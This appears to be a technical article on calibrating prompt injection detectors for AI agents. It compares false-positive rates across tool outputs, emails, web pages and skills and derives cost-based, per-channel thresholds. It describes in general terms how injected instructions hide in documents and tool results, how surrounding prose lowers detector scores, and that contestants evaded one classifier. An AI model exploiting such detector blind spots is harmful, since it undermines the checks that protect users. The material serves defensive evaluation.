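| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 61.1% | 21.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
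| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

(Ordinary text here means short passages from emails, web pages and the README files that introduce software projects.)

A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary text can be much lower or higher than its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flags little ordinary text, but it flags so many harmless tool outputs that it is unusable on them. Qualifire Sentinel flags a lot of ordinary text and almost no tool outputs. The flagged outputs are often trivial. For example, PIGuard gives its maximum score to a message whose full text is "Password updated."

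The ranking of detectors by false-positive rate carried over fairly well between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu compared rankings using Kendall's τ (unrelated to the benchmark's name), which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For false-positive rates, it was 0.67, which means that in roughly five of every six pairs of detectors, the one with fewer false alarms on AgentDojo also had fewer on τ-bench. For attacks caught, it was 0.28 between the same two benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo.

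Even the 0.67 helps only with choosing a detector, not with setting a threshold, because a detector can keep its rank while its rate changes a lot, as ProtectAI v2's does between 30.1% and 66.9%.

### Why detection varies so much

Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs similar in form to their training data. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It also includes 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. Inside τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those carrying attacks it hadn't, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text changed. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no text from either benchmark in its training datasets, but those datasets do include instructions planted in documents and tool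 responses. Only these two detectors had enough published information to check, so the explanation is plausible but untested for the other thirteen.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) shows how surrounding text can hide an attack. ProtectAI v2 gave a set of harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. To check whether the added length caused the drop, Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of either coherent prose or meaningless padding. The average score was 0.007 in the prose and 0.600 in the padding. Sensitivity measured on bare attack strings is therefore a poor guide to sensitivity on the same strings in an email.

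Formatting also affects false alarms, and an operator can often change it. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. (The 20.0% is lower than the 29.5% in the table because this test used only the outputs that stayed clean when attacks were planted.) Sheltron accepts a label for the type of text in its input. Labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

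These improvements are easy to make, but they made neither of the weak detectors that Liu re-tested at a 1% false-positive rate effective. At that rate, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks. The figures also come from simulated tools and fixed attacks, and Liu chose where to plant the attacks in τ-bench, so the percentages will differ in a live system.

### Harmless text about attacks

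Text that discusses security, whatever its format, is hard for detectors to classify. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts about subjects such as system prompts, vulnerabilities and prompt injection from public sets of chatbot conversations and instructions, and wrote another 600 to be difficult. Their best detector, which had a false-positive rate of 1.2% on ordinary prompts, flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the ones they wrote. ProtectAI v2 flagged 22% of all 1,472 prompts, and a simple list of suspicious phrases flagged 23%, although that list caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test set.

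Shire and Kim stress that these are rates on deliberately hard text and don't predict false alarms in ordinary use. They can still go into an estimate. If a share *h* of a channel's harmless text is of this hard kind, the channel's false-positive rate is

$$f = (1-h)\, f_{\text{ordinary}} + h\, f_{\text{hard}}$$

The best detector's false-positive rate is 31% on text about AI security and 1.2% on other text. With the same threshold, its overall false-positive rate would be about 1.5% on a channel where 1% of the text is about AI security, 2.7% on one where 5% is, and about 16% in a security team's inbox, where half the messages might be about it.

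A text's subject matter can cause false alarms even when the text doesn't mention AI. Shire and Kim's DistilBERT detector flagged 0.2% of harmless medical questions and 25% of harmless text from the European Court of Human Rights, though the legal figure varied widely between training runs. On computer code, it raised few false alarms but caught only 44% of attacks, compared with 99% or more in medicine, law and finance. Averaging over the four subjects would hide both problems.

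After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security prompts to the training data as hard examples, the best detector's false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the written prompts but stayed at 31% on the public prompts. The added examples resembled the written prompts, so a developer who had tested only on the written prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved.

### Thresholds that carried over

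Thresholds do sometimes still work on new text. *LLMail-Inject*, the email attack contest, set its detectors' thresholds on an earlier test set and 300 synthetic emails, aiming for a false-positive rate below 5%. It then tested the same thresholds on 1,000 emails from the Enron collection, a public archive of a real company's mail. Those emails were longer and messier, and full of ordinary requests such as "please send the report".

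| Detector | False alarms on Enron emails |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-3 | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-4 | 5.7% |
| Language model acting as judge | 5.0% |
| Any of the above | 10.0% |

TaskTracker checks a language model's internal activity for signs that outside text has diverted the model from its task. With 1,000 emails, a measured 5.7% is compatible with a true rate of 5%, so no detector clearly missed the target. But 5% is a loose target, and staying near it is weak evidence that a threshold set for 0.1% would hold. The text classifier had a perfect result, but contestants found it the easiest detector to get past.

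Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) set a stricter target in *SearchInject*. Their system scores the pages that a search engine retrieves for a language model and withholds suspicious ones. They chose the threshold that caught the most attacks while withholding no more than 0.5% of clean results. It withheld 0.498% of clean results in the calibration data. On new queries over the same collection of scientific abstracts, it withheld 0.59%, 0.62% and 0.65% with three search methods.

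An overshoot like this is partly to be expected, because a threshold set exactly at the limit on one sample will exceed the limit on new text about half the time, even if the kind of text stays the same. Zhou and colleagues didn't report how many clean results they calibrated on, so we can't tell how much of the increase was due to chance. For most purposes, the drift is small. It reduces the odds that an alarm is real by less than a quarter, whereas moving ProtectAI v2 from web pages to tool outputs reduces them by a factor of 60 or more, assuming it catches the same share of attacks.

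### A misplaced threshold or an inadequate detector

When a detector does badly on a new channel, its scores for attacks and harmless inputs may still be well separated, in which case moving the threshold fixes the problem. Or the two sets of scores may overlap so much that no threshold works.

Biswas found an example of each. He set every detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on 399 harmless standalone prompts, then kept it fixed while testing on emails and tables from BIPIA. The attacks were instructions to do things like translate the answer or reply in emoji.

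At its fixed threshold, ProtectAI v2 missed 69% of these attacks and raised false alarms on 40% of the harmless documents. Its AUROC was 0.42, so a harmless document usually scored higher than an attack. To allow only 1% false alarms on the BIPIA documents themselves, Biswas had to raise the threshold to the very top of the scale, where the detector missed 99% of the attacks. Operators in this position need a different detector for that channel, or none.

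In the other example, Biswas asked a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether each input contained an injection. It missed 80.5% of the attacks, but its AUROC was 0.91 and it raised false alarms on only about 0.1% of the harmless documents. Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong. It was too high for this text, and lowering it would catch more attacks while keeping false alarms within the 1% allowance.

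That may be too generous, because he doesn't report how many attacks the model catches once the threshold is reset, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a 1% false-positive rate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which would produce too many false alarms to use. On AgentDojo, Liu measured an AUROC of 0.83 for PIGuard, which caught 2.1% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The same Qwen model, with a different prompt, had an AUROC of 0.90 there and caught 57.4%. The only safe check is to reset the threshold on the channel's own harmless text and count the attacks that still score above it.

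Measuring errors on a channel's own text can also show when a high detection rate depends on flagging too much harmless text. On a group of BIPIA scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 78% of attacks at its fixed threshold, but its false-positive rate had risen from 1% to 14.5%. With the threshold reset to allow 1% false positives, it caught 32%.

Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the detectors they trained, and none kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above while flagging fewer than 10% of the harmless security prompts from public sources. The lowest rate the best detector could reach while meeting that F1 requirement was about 23%. About a third of the hard harmless prompts scored above 0.9, well within the range of attack scores. Rescaling the scores to make them more accurate as probabilities couldn't help, because it leaves the inputs in the same order.

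### Collecting the samples

For each channel, the operator needs one set of harmless inputs to set the threshold, another to test it, and some attacks. All of them should be in the exact form the detector will receive, including field names, markup and any truncation.

Evaluators can easily choose the wrong harmless text. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a comparison published by Mozilla.ai in 2025, tested detectors on BIPIA's attacks in emails and in tables. For both tests it took its harmless examples from WildGuardMix, a general dataset for AI safety research. Its precision figures for email therefore measure how well a detector tells attacks in emails from harmless text of another kind. In an agent's mailbox, the detector has to tell those attacks from harmless emails.

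For tools that the operator controls, Liu's replay method works well. The operator runs typical calls on data that no outsider could have touched. For open channels such as the web, the operator has to sample real traffic, which may contain attacks. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 30,000 web pages will probably contain no attacks, while a sample of 30,000 skills at 1 in 50 would contain about 600. An attack mislabelled as harmless inflates the false-positive rate only if the detector flags it, so the operator needs to review just the alarms and remove the real attacks.

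To build the attack set, the operator can plant known attacks in the channel's own documents, in places where an outsider could write. About a hundred attacks are enough for a usable estimate of the detector's sensitivity. If it catches 95 of 100, its sensitivity to attacks of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%, and the likelihood ratio of an alarm varies by only about a tenth across that range. Estimating the false-positive rate takes far more data.

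### How many harmless samples are enough

Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on Liu's 339 AgentDojo outputs. By the rule of three, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3/339, or about 0.9%. Suppose an email detector with 95% sensitivity had the same record, in a channel where 1 email in 10,000 carries an attack. About 1% of its alarms would be real if its true false-positive rate were 0.9%, compared with about 49% if the rate were 0.01%. Zero false alarms on 339 samples is consistent with either rate.

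To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless samples without a single alarm, and more if there are any:

| False alarms in the sample | 95% upper limit on the number expected | Samples needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 170,000 |

The upper limit on the rate is the value in the middle column divided by the number of samples. For Liu's 339 outputs, one false alarm would have raised the limit from 0.9% to 1.4%.

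An operator can use the same limits to decide how much margin to leave when setting a threshold. Suppose the target is a 1% false-positive rate and the operator has 1,000 harmless samples. If exactly 10 of them score above the threshold, the chance of meeting the target on new text is slightly worse than even. For 95% confidence, only 4 should score above it, because the upper limit is 9.2 for 4 alarms and 10.5 for 5. A small sample therefore requires a higher threshold, which misses more attacks. With 10,000 samples, the operator could allow about 83 alarms, or 0.83% of the samples rather than 0.4%.

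As with base rates, these limits hold only for independent samples. Liu's attack tests on AgentDojo counted 195 harmless outputs three times, once for each type of attack, for a total of 585. At a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold therefore depended on the one or two highest-scoring outputs. One language model used as a judge caught an estimated 55% of attacks, with a 95% range of 27% to 75%. Liu traced the width of that range to a few high-scoring harmless outputs.

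Near-copies should therefore count as one sample, and everything from one sender, website or tool should go into the same set. If emails from one newsletter were in both sets, the test would partly measure how well the threshold fits that newsletter. The test set also must not be used for any earlier decision. If an operator tries six detectors with three ways of formatting the text and keeps the best combination, its score on the samples used to choose it was probably helped by luck. The operator can detect this only by testing on samples that played no part in the choice.

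A new version of a detector needs a new threshold, even if only the random starting point of its training has changed. Shire and Kim trained their best detector five times on the same data, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. Traffic also changes, so the measurements need to be repeated after launch.

### Whether the scores are fine enough to threshold

Even with plenty of samples, a threshold can only fall between two scores that the detector produces. This is a particular problem for language models that report their confidence as a number. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a detector that asks a model how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that a tool call or its result doesn't fit the user's request. In the documentation's test on 500 harmless and 500 harmful records of agents at work, the detector caught 98.6% of the harmful records at a 1% false-positive rate when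 it used GPT-4.1 mini. With the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, it caught none at that rate, despite an AUROC of 0.94.

In the same table, nano's precision was 98.2% at a threshold that catches at least 80% of harmful records. That works out to 7 or 8 false alarms among the 500 harmless records, a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. At a rate of 1%, nano caught nothing. Several harmless records probably shared the top score with most of the harmful ones, so a threshold high enough to exclude those harmless records excluded every harmful record too.

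A later version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reports a different test, with 1,486 harmful records and only 97 harmless ones. GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini all caught nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. One false alarm among 97 harmless records is already a rate of 1.03%, so a single harmless record with the top score is enough to produce a zero. The zeros therefore reflect the small sample as well as the coarse scores, and they don't show that the three models are bad detectors. GPT-4.1 mini's precision at 95% sensitivity implies two false alarms, a rate of about 2%. Because it caught nothing at 1%, the test can't support a threshold stricter than about 2% for that model.

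An operator can check for this by listing the distinct scores that a detector gives to a channel's harmless samples and counting how often each occurs. If 2% of the harmless samples share the highest score, no threshold can give a false-positive rate between zero and 2%, and a threshold that gives zero catches no attacks.

The same model can sometimes produce a finer score. Liu and Biswas both asked their language models a yes-or-no question and used the probability the model assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer. This score can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so the operator has more choice in where to set the threshold. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it doesn't guarantee that the scores will separate attacks from harmless inputs.

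## Choosing a threshold for each channel

The best threshold for a channel depends partly on what happens after an alarm. If every alarm discards a document, a false alarm deprives the user of whatever value that document had, but if an alarm only adds a sentence of caution, a false alarm does almost no harm and the threshold can be much lower. An operator should therefore decide how the agent will respond to an alarm before setting the threshold.

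### What each response costs

Blocking a whole page or email may leave the agent unable to finish its task. Removing only the suspicious passage keeps the rest of the document, but a false alarm can still delete a sentence the user needed.

The warning that Claude Code's detector adds is much less disruptive. It is an instruction to treat the text as suspect and keep to what the user asked for, and the agent can still use the page if it is harmless.

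Anthropic also limits the disruption from false alarms in a separate check on the agent's actions. When that check blocks an action, Claude Code receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually causes only one retry. The system stops and turns to the user only after 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. The check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so a session with 250 checked actions would contain one false block on average. Long tasks would rarely finish if each false block ended the session.

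Asking the user takes their attention, and people stop reading requests that they nearly always approve. Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission requests. If they approved attacks at the same rate, asking would stop only 7% of the attacks.

Halting the agent needs a stricter threshold than sending one item to a reviewer. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector that flags individual calls when an agent may be leaking information. The flags cluster within sessions, so the share of harmless calls flagged doesn't show how many harmless sessions a halt would interrupt. With a threshold that halted at most 1 in 20 of the sessions where the agent refused to leak, the detector caught 26% of the leaking sessions by their first leak. A looser threshold, suited to reviewing single calls, caught far more.

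### The lowest-cost rule

Suppose an input has probability *p* of containing an attack, given its score and its channel. An alarm is a mistake if the input is harmless, so raising one has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{miss}}}$$

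The left side is the odds of an attack after seeing the score. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the channel's prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the score, *L*(*x*), which is how many times likelier the exact score *x* is for an attack than for a harmless input. Substituting and rearranging gives the rule for raising an alarm:

$$L(x) > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{miss}}}$$

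The first factor on the right is the number of harmless inputs per attack. If attacks become ten times rarer, a score must be ten times stronger evidence to justify an alarm, but it only needs to be a tenth as strong if a missed attack does ten times as much harm.

(*L*(*x*) differs from the likelihood ratio of an alarm, *s*/*f*, which averages over every score above the threshold. The threshold depends on the weakest score that still deserves an alarm, and the average includes much stronger ones.)

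*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version of the rule, in which correct decisions can have costs too. Each cost in the rule is the difference in cost between the wrong decision and the right one on the same input. For an agent, the cost of a miss is therefore the harm an alarm would have prevented, which can be much less than the harm an attack could do. If the agent ignores 90% of injections without help, or if a warning stops only half of the rest, the cost of a miss is proportionally lower.

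Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card transaction. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the transaction, it earns 2% of the amount if the transaction is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 transaction when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 transaction when it exceeds about 4%, so it should sometimes refuse a transaction that is very probably legitimate.

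An agent that can make payments is like the $1,000 transaction, and one that can only write summaries is closer to the $100 one, so the same channel may need a different threshold for each agent. *Removable Defects* (2026) derives the same likelihood-ratio rule for deciding when a system should escalate, and argues that a system is badly built if its threshold can't change with the stakes.

### The rule on three channels

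Suppose a detector's scores for harmless inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, its scores for attacks follow one with mean 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2.33, it has a 1% false-positive rate and catches 95% of attacks, like the detector in the three-channel example. The likelihood ratio of a score *x* is the height of the attack curve divided by the height of the harmless curve:

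$$L(x) = \frac{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{4x-8}$$

At a score of 2, halfway between the means, the ratio is 1. Setting it equal to the right side of the rule and solving for *x* gives the threshold:

$$t = 2 + \frac{1}{4}\ln\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{miss}}}\right)$$

If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, and the base rates are those of the three-channel example, the results are:

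| Channel | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 100 | 3.15 | 0.08% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Emails | 10 | 2.58 | 0.5% | 92% | 1.8% |
| Skills | 0.049 | 1.25 | 10.6% | 99.7% | 16% |

In the skills row, a score of 1.25 raises an alarm even though a harmless skill is about 20 times as likely as an attack to get that score. Because 1 skill in 50 is an attack, a skill with that score still has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one. That is just high enough to justify an alarm when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

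Web pages and emails that score exactly at their thresholds, 3.15 and 2.58, also have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an attack. The PPVs differ because each is an average over everything above the channel's threshold, and a larger share of the skills above their threshold have very high scores.

A PPV of 1% is the right result here because missing one attack is assumed to be as bad as blocking 1,000 harmless web pages, and this threshold blocks only 99 for each attack it stops. An operator who finds that absurd must believe that a miss is less bad than 99 blocked pages. Recalculating with the lower figure gives a higher threshold. Raising the PPV while keeping the lower threshold requires a better detector or a second check.

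An operator can also use both warnings and blocks on the same channel. Suppose a warning disrupts the agent's work a fiftieth as much as a block and prevents half the harm of an attack, while a block prevents all of it. It is then worth warning the agent about web pages that score above 2.35 and blocking those that score above 3.32. The operator would attach warnings to just under 1% of harmless pages and block fewer than 1 in 2,000. For skills, the two thresholds would be 0.44 and 1.41.

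Real scores rarely follow normal curves, and an operator may have too few attacks to estimate the likelihood ratio at an exact score. A simpler way to find the same threshold is to try many candidates on the channel's own samples and calculate the average cost per input for each:

$$C = (1-\pi)\, f\, c_{\text{false alarm}} + \pi\,(1-s)\, c_{\text{miss}}$$

The candidate with the lowest *C* is the threshold to use. This needs only the false-positive rate and sensitivity at each candidate.

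### One cut-off on the probability

All three thresholds correspond to the same probability of an attack. Solving the first inequality for *p* gives

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{false alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

which is 1/1,001 in the example. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this formula to the alerts that a company's security staff have to sort through, replacing the usual cut-off of 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 is right only if a false alarm and a miss cost the same.

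An operator can use one cut-off for every channel if the score is a calibrated probability that includes the channel's base rate. Calibrated means, for example, that about 20% of the inputs given a probability of 0.2 are attacks. Separate cut-offs on the raw score lead to the same alarms, so the operator can choose whichever method is easier to implement.

Most detectors' scores reflect the share of attacks in their training data. Elkan proves how to convert such a probability when only the base rate changes. If *b* is the base rate in training and *b*′ is the base rate in the channel, then

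$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{b'}{1-b'} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

The logarithm of the odds shifts by a constant. For a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, the last term is zero, and the constant is −11.5 for web pages, −9.2 for emails and −3.9 for skills. A score of 0.9 then becomes a probability of 0.009% for a web page, 0.09% for an email and 15.5% for a skill. If the cut-off is a probability of 1 in 1,001, only the skill triggers an alarm; the email is just below the cut-off and the web page is far below it. On the detector's original scale, the equivalent cut-offs are 0.990 for web pages, 0.909 for emails and 0.047 for skills.

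Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, reach the same correction by multiplying each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescaling so the results add up to 1. When the new base rate is unknown, their method starts with the base rate from training, corrects every score, takes the average corrected probability as the new estimate of the base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

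In a test on artificial data, with a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from each class, the method estimated one class's share at 14.7% when the true share was 10%. The standard method, which for two classes amounts to the Rogan–Gladen correction, estimated 18.1%. Correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved using the true share. But 10% was the lowest share tested, and an error of several percentage points would far exceed the base rate of any channel discussed here. For rare attacks, confirming a sample of alarms by hand is much safer.

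The log-odds shift is valid only if attacks in the new channel resemble the attacks in training, and harmless inputs resemble the harmless inputs in training. This is often far from true for prompt injection detectors. Adding a constant can't correct the scores of a detector like ProtectAI v2, which flags hardly any ordinary web pages but most of the records from the simulated shop and airline. The operator has to calibrate the detector on each channel's own text first, and can then use the shift to adjust for changes in that channel's base rate.

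Calibration on other text may not carry over either. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) calibrated Prompt Guard 2 on 2,000 examples and tested it on 47,611 others, drawn from four collections. The larger version's predicted probabilities still differed from the observed share of attacks by 57 percentage points on average. At the default cut-off of 0.5, both versions missed more than 90% of attacks. Attacks made up 88% of the test inputs, so the 57 points aren't an error rate for ordinary traffic, but operators clearly need to check a calibrated score wherever they plan to use it. If a miss is treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the paper's illustrative example, the cut-off would be about 1% instead of 50%.

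### How exact the numbers have to be

Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the base rate, even a large error in estimating the base rate changes the threshold only moderately. In the worked example, a tenfold error moves it by 0.58. Overestimating the rate of attacks on web pages tenfold would roughly double the total loss from false alarms and misses, while underestimating it tenfold would raise that loss by 44%. The measured share of malicious skills ranges from 0.16% to 11.9%, which corresponds to thresholds from 1.88 down to 0.77.

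The same arithmetic applies to the cost ratio, which is often harder to estimate than the base rate. Nobody can say whether a stolen password is as bad as 500 unnecessary warnings or 2,000, but the choice changes the threshold by only 0.35.

Saerens and colleagues mention that one can avoid estimating the base rate by choosing the rule that does best under the least favourable base rate. In the worked example, this puts the threshold at about 0.56 on every channel and flags 29% of harmless inputs. On web pages, the expected loss would be about 100 times that of the threshold based on the assumed rate, so a rough estimate of the base rate is much better than none.

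### Other ways to set thresholds

Operators often use simpler rules. To compare them, suppose that in a day an agent service reads 1,000,000 web pages containing 10 attacks, 100,000 emails containing 10 attacks and 1,000 skills containing 20 attacks. A miss is again as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

| Rule | Thresholds (web, email, skills) | False alarms | Attacks missed, of 40 | Total cost, in false alarms |
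|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false-positive rate everywhere | 2.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 11,010 | 1.9 | 12,900 |
| Best single threshold | 2.83, 2.83, 2.83 | 2,570 | 4.8 | 7,400 |
| Equal PPV (2.3%) | 3.43, 2.67, −1.11 | 1,540 | 3.7 | 5,300 |
| Lowest expected cost | 3.15, 2.58, 1.25 | 1,420 | 2.8 | 4,200 |

The lowest-cost rule has the lowest total cost by design. Here it also produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than either the best single threshold or the best equal-PPV rule, so its advantage over them doesn't depend on the exact value assigned to a miss.

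In this example, using a single threshold is the same as setting equal false-positive rates, because harmless inputs get the same scores on every channel. With a real detector, the two rules can be very different. A single threshold for ProtectAI v2 would cause a large number of false alarms on the shop and airline records. Setting a separate threshold for each channel to give the same false-positive rate would fix that without an estimate of the base rate, so it is a reasonable starting point. However, most of the false alarms would still be on web pages, where the detector would catch few attacks in return.

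Thresholds should be set so that the probability of an attack at the threshold is the same in every channel. Equal PPV would let everyone who sees an alarm trust it to the same degree, but PPV is an average over all of a channel's alarms. To match the web pages' PPV of 2.3%, the threshold for skills has to be so low that it flags 87% of harmless skills, and the extra alarms catch almost no additional attacks. A PPV target below 2% would be impossible to meet on skills, because flagging every skill already gives a PPV of 2%.

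### Sharing a limited number of alarms

Sometimes the main constraint on a threshold is how many alarms people can review. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) defines a good threshold either as the one that catches the most attacks within a false-alarm limit, or as the one that maximises the benefit of detections minus the harm of false alarms. It uses the first definition because its experiments don't measure how much harm a false alarm does.

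The workload from false alarms depends on how often a detector makes a decision as well as on its false-positive rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which tests detectors for attacks on industrial plants, converts false-positive rates into false alarms per day. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about 3 false alarms a day and 1% means about 29. Another detector in the paper makes about one decision for every 20 that this one makes, so it would raise far fewer false alarms at the same rate.

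False positives from separate thresholds also add up. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) uses seven detectors to look for fraud against agents that spend money. If each detector has a 10% false-positive rate, 47% of harmless transactions end up in review. The paper therefore sets one threshold for the combined decision.

To see how channels should share a limit, suppose channel *k* receives *N*ₖ inputs a day and a missed attack there does harm *H*ₖ. Lowering that channel's threshold slightly adds some false alarms and catches some more attacks. Among inputs with a score just below the threshold, there are

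$$\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_k} \times L_k(t_k)$$

attacks for each harmless input. Multiplying by *H*ₖ gives the harm prevented per extra false alarm. If this figure is higher for skills than for web pages, the operator can raise the web threshold enough to lose one false alarm, lower the skills threshold enough to gain one, and prevent more harm with the same total. Only when no such swap helps is the division the best possible, which requires

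$$\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_k} \times L_k(t_k) \times H_k = \lambda \quad \text{for every channel } k$$

where λ is the same number everywhere. The traffic *N*ₖ drops out. A busy channel uses up more of the limit, but its size alone doesn't change how suspicious an input has to be relative to inputs elsewhere. (If the limit covers all alarms, including the true ones, the probability of an attack replaces the odds. When attacks are rare, the two are almost equal.)

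This is the lowest-cost rule with λ in place of the cost of a false alarm. The operator adjusts λ until the total number of false alarms fits the limit. For the traffic in the comparison above, with 300 false alarms a day and missed attacks equally harmful in every channel, the thresholds are 3.63 for web pages, 3.05 for emails and 1.72 for skills. They miss between 5 and 6 of the 40 attacks. With the same number of false alarms, thresholds that give every channel the same PPV miss between 6 and 7, and a single threshold for all channels misses about 12.

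At these thresholds, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 150. The limit therefore forces the operator to treat a miss as 150 times as bad as a false alarm. If the operator believes a miss is 1,000 times as bad, reviewing more alarms would be worthwhile.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* also points out that one channel can have a very high false-positive rate while the overall rate stays within its limit. Here, 4.3% of harmless skills raise an alarm, compared with 0.014% of harmless web pages, even though the overall limit is met. An operator who needs to protect skill authors from false accusations can add a separate limit for skills. The paper doesn't claim to control each group's false-positive rate in its own tests, because several of its task groups had too few harmless or harmful examples to set and check a separate threshold.

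### The objection that rare attacks get the least protection

Under the lowest-cost rule, an attack in a web page has a 20% chance of getting past the detector, compared with 0.3% for an attack in a skill. Someone harmed by a web page attack may reasonably ask why the detector was set to miss more attacks there, and the rarity of such attacks is a poor justification to give them. An attacker can also exploit the difference by moving to the channel with the higher threshold.

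A user who opens a random web page is much safer than one who installs a random skill, even though the detector is less likely to catch an attack in a web page than in a skill. About 2 in a million web pages are attacks that get through, compared with about 59 in a million skills.

The rule also gives rare attacks more weight if they do more harm. If a successful attack from a web page did ten times the damage of one from an email, the two channels would have the same threshold, 2.58, because the greater harm would exactly cancel the lower base rate. For web pages to have the same threshold as skills, a web attack would have to do about 2,000 times as much harm as an attack in a skill. That seems unlikely, since a malicious skill can include its own code.

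None of this fully answers the objection, because the lowest-cost rule depends only on total harm, not on who suffers it. An operator who thinks every channel deserves some minimum protection can require, say, 95% sensitivity everywhere. On web pages, that would lower the threshold to 2.36 and raise the number of false alarms from about 810 to 9,300 per million pages, while catching 1.5 more attacks. The rule would give the same threshold if one missed web attack were as bad as 24,000 false alarms. A minimum can be a sensible choice, especially when the base rate is uncertain, but the operator should know about this tradeoff.

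### Tuberculin tests

Doctors have long used different cut-offs for different groups of patients. In a tuberculin skin test, for example, a health worker injects protein from the tuberculosis bacterium into the forearm and measures the width of any hard swelling two or three days later. A wider swelling is stronger evidence of infection.

CDC's *Targeted Tuberculin Testing and Treatment of Latent Tuberculosis Infection* (2000), a joint statement by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the American Thoracic Society, sets three cut-offs based on the test's accuracy and how common tuberculosis is in each group:

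| Swelling that counts as positive | Who it applies to |
|---|---|
| 5 mm | People with HIV or a suppressed immune system, recent contacts of someone with infectious tuberculosis, people whose chest X-ray suggests earlier disease |
| 10 mm | Recent immigrants from countries with high rates, people who inject drugs, residents and staff of places such as prisons and nursing homes, young children, people with certain illnesses |
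| 15 mm | People with no particular risk |

The statement justifies the high cut-off with the argument about false alarms. In many areas, between 0.1% and 1% of children starting school were infected. If the test caught every infection and had a false-positive rate of 1%, about 9% of positive results would be real where 0.1% of children were infected, and about half where 1% were. Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but misses more infections. The statement also advises against routinely testing people at low risk. An agent's operator can likewise choose not to routinely check a channel that outsiders can barely write to.

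According to CDC's *Tuberculin Skin Testing* (2020), the cut-off for each group also depends on how likely an infected person is to become ill, which is a measure of harm. This is one reason people with HIV are in the 5 mm group. In the studies behind the 2000 statement, infected people with HIV developed active tuberculosis at rates of 35 to 162 cases per 1,000 people a year. HIV can also weaken the reaction to the test, so the same infection may produce a smaller swelling. The 5 mm cut-off therefore reflects the base rate, the harm and the test's behaviour in that group, as a channel's threshold should.

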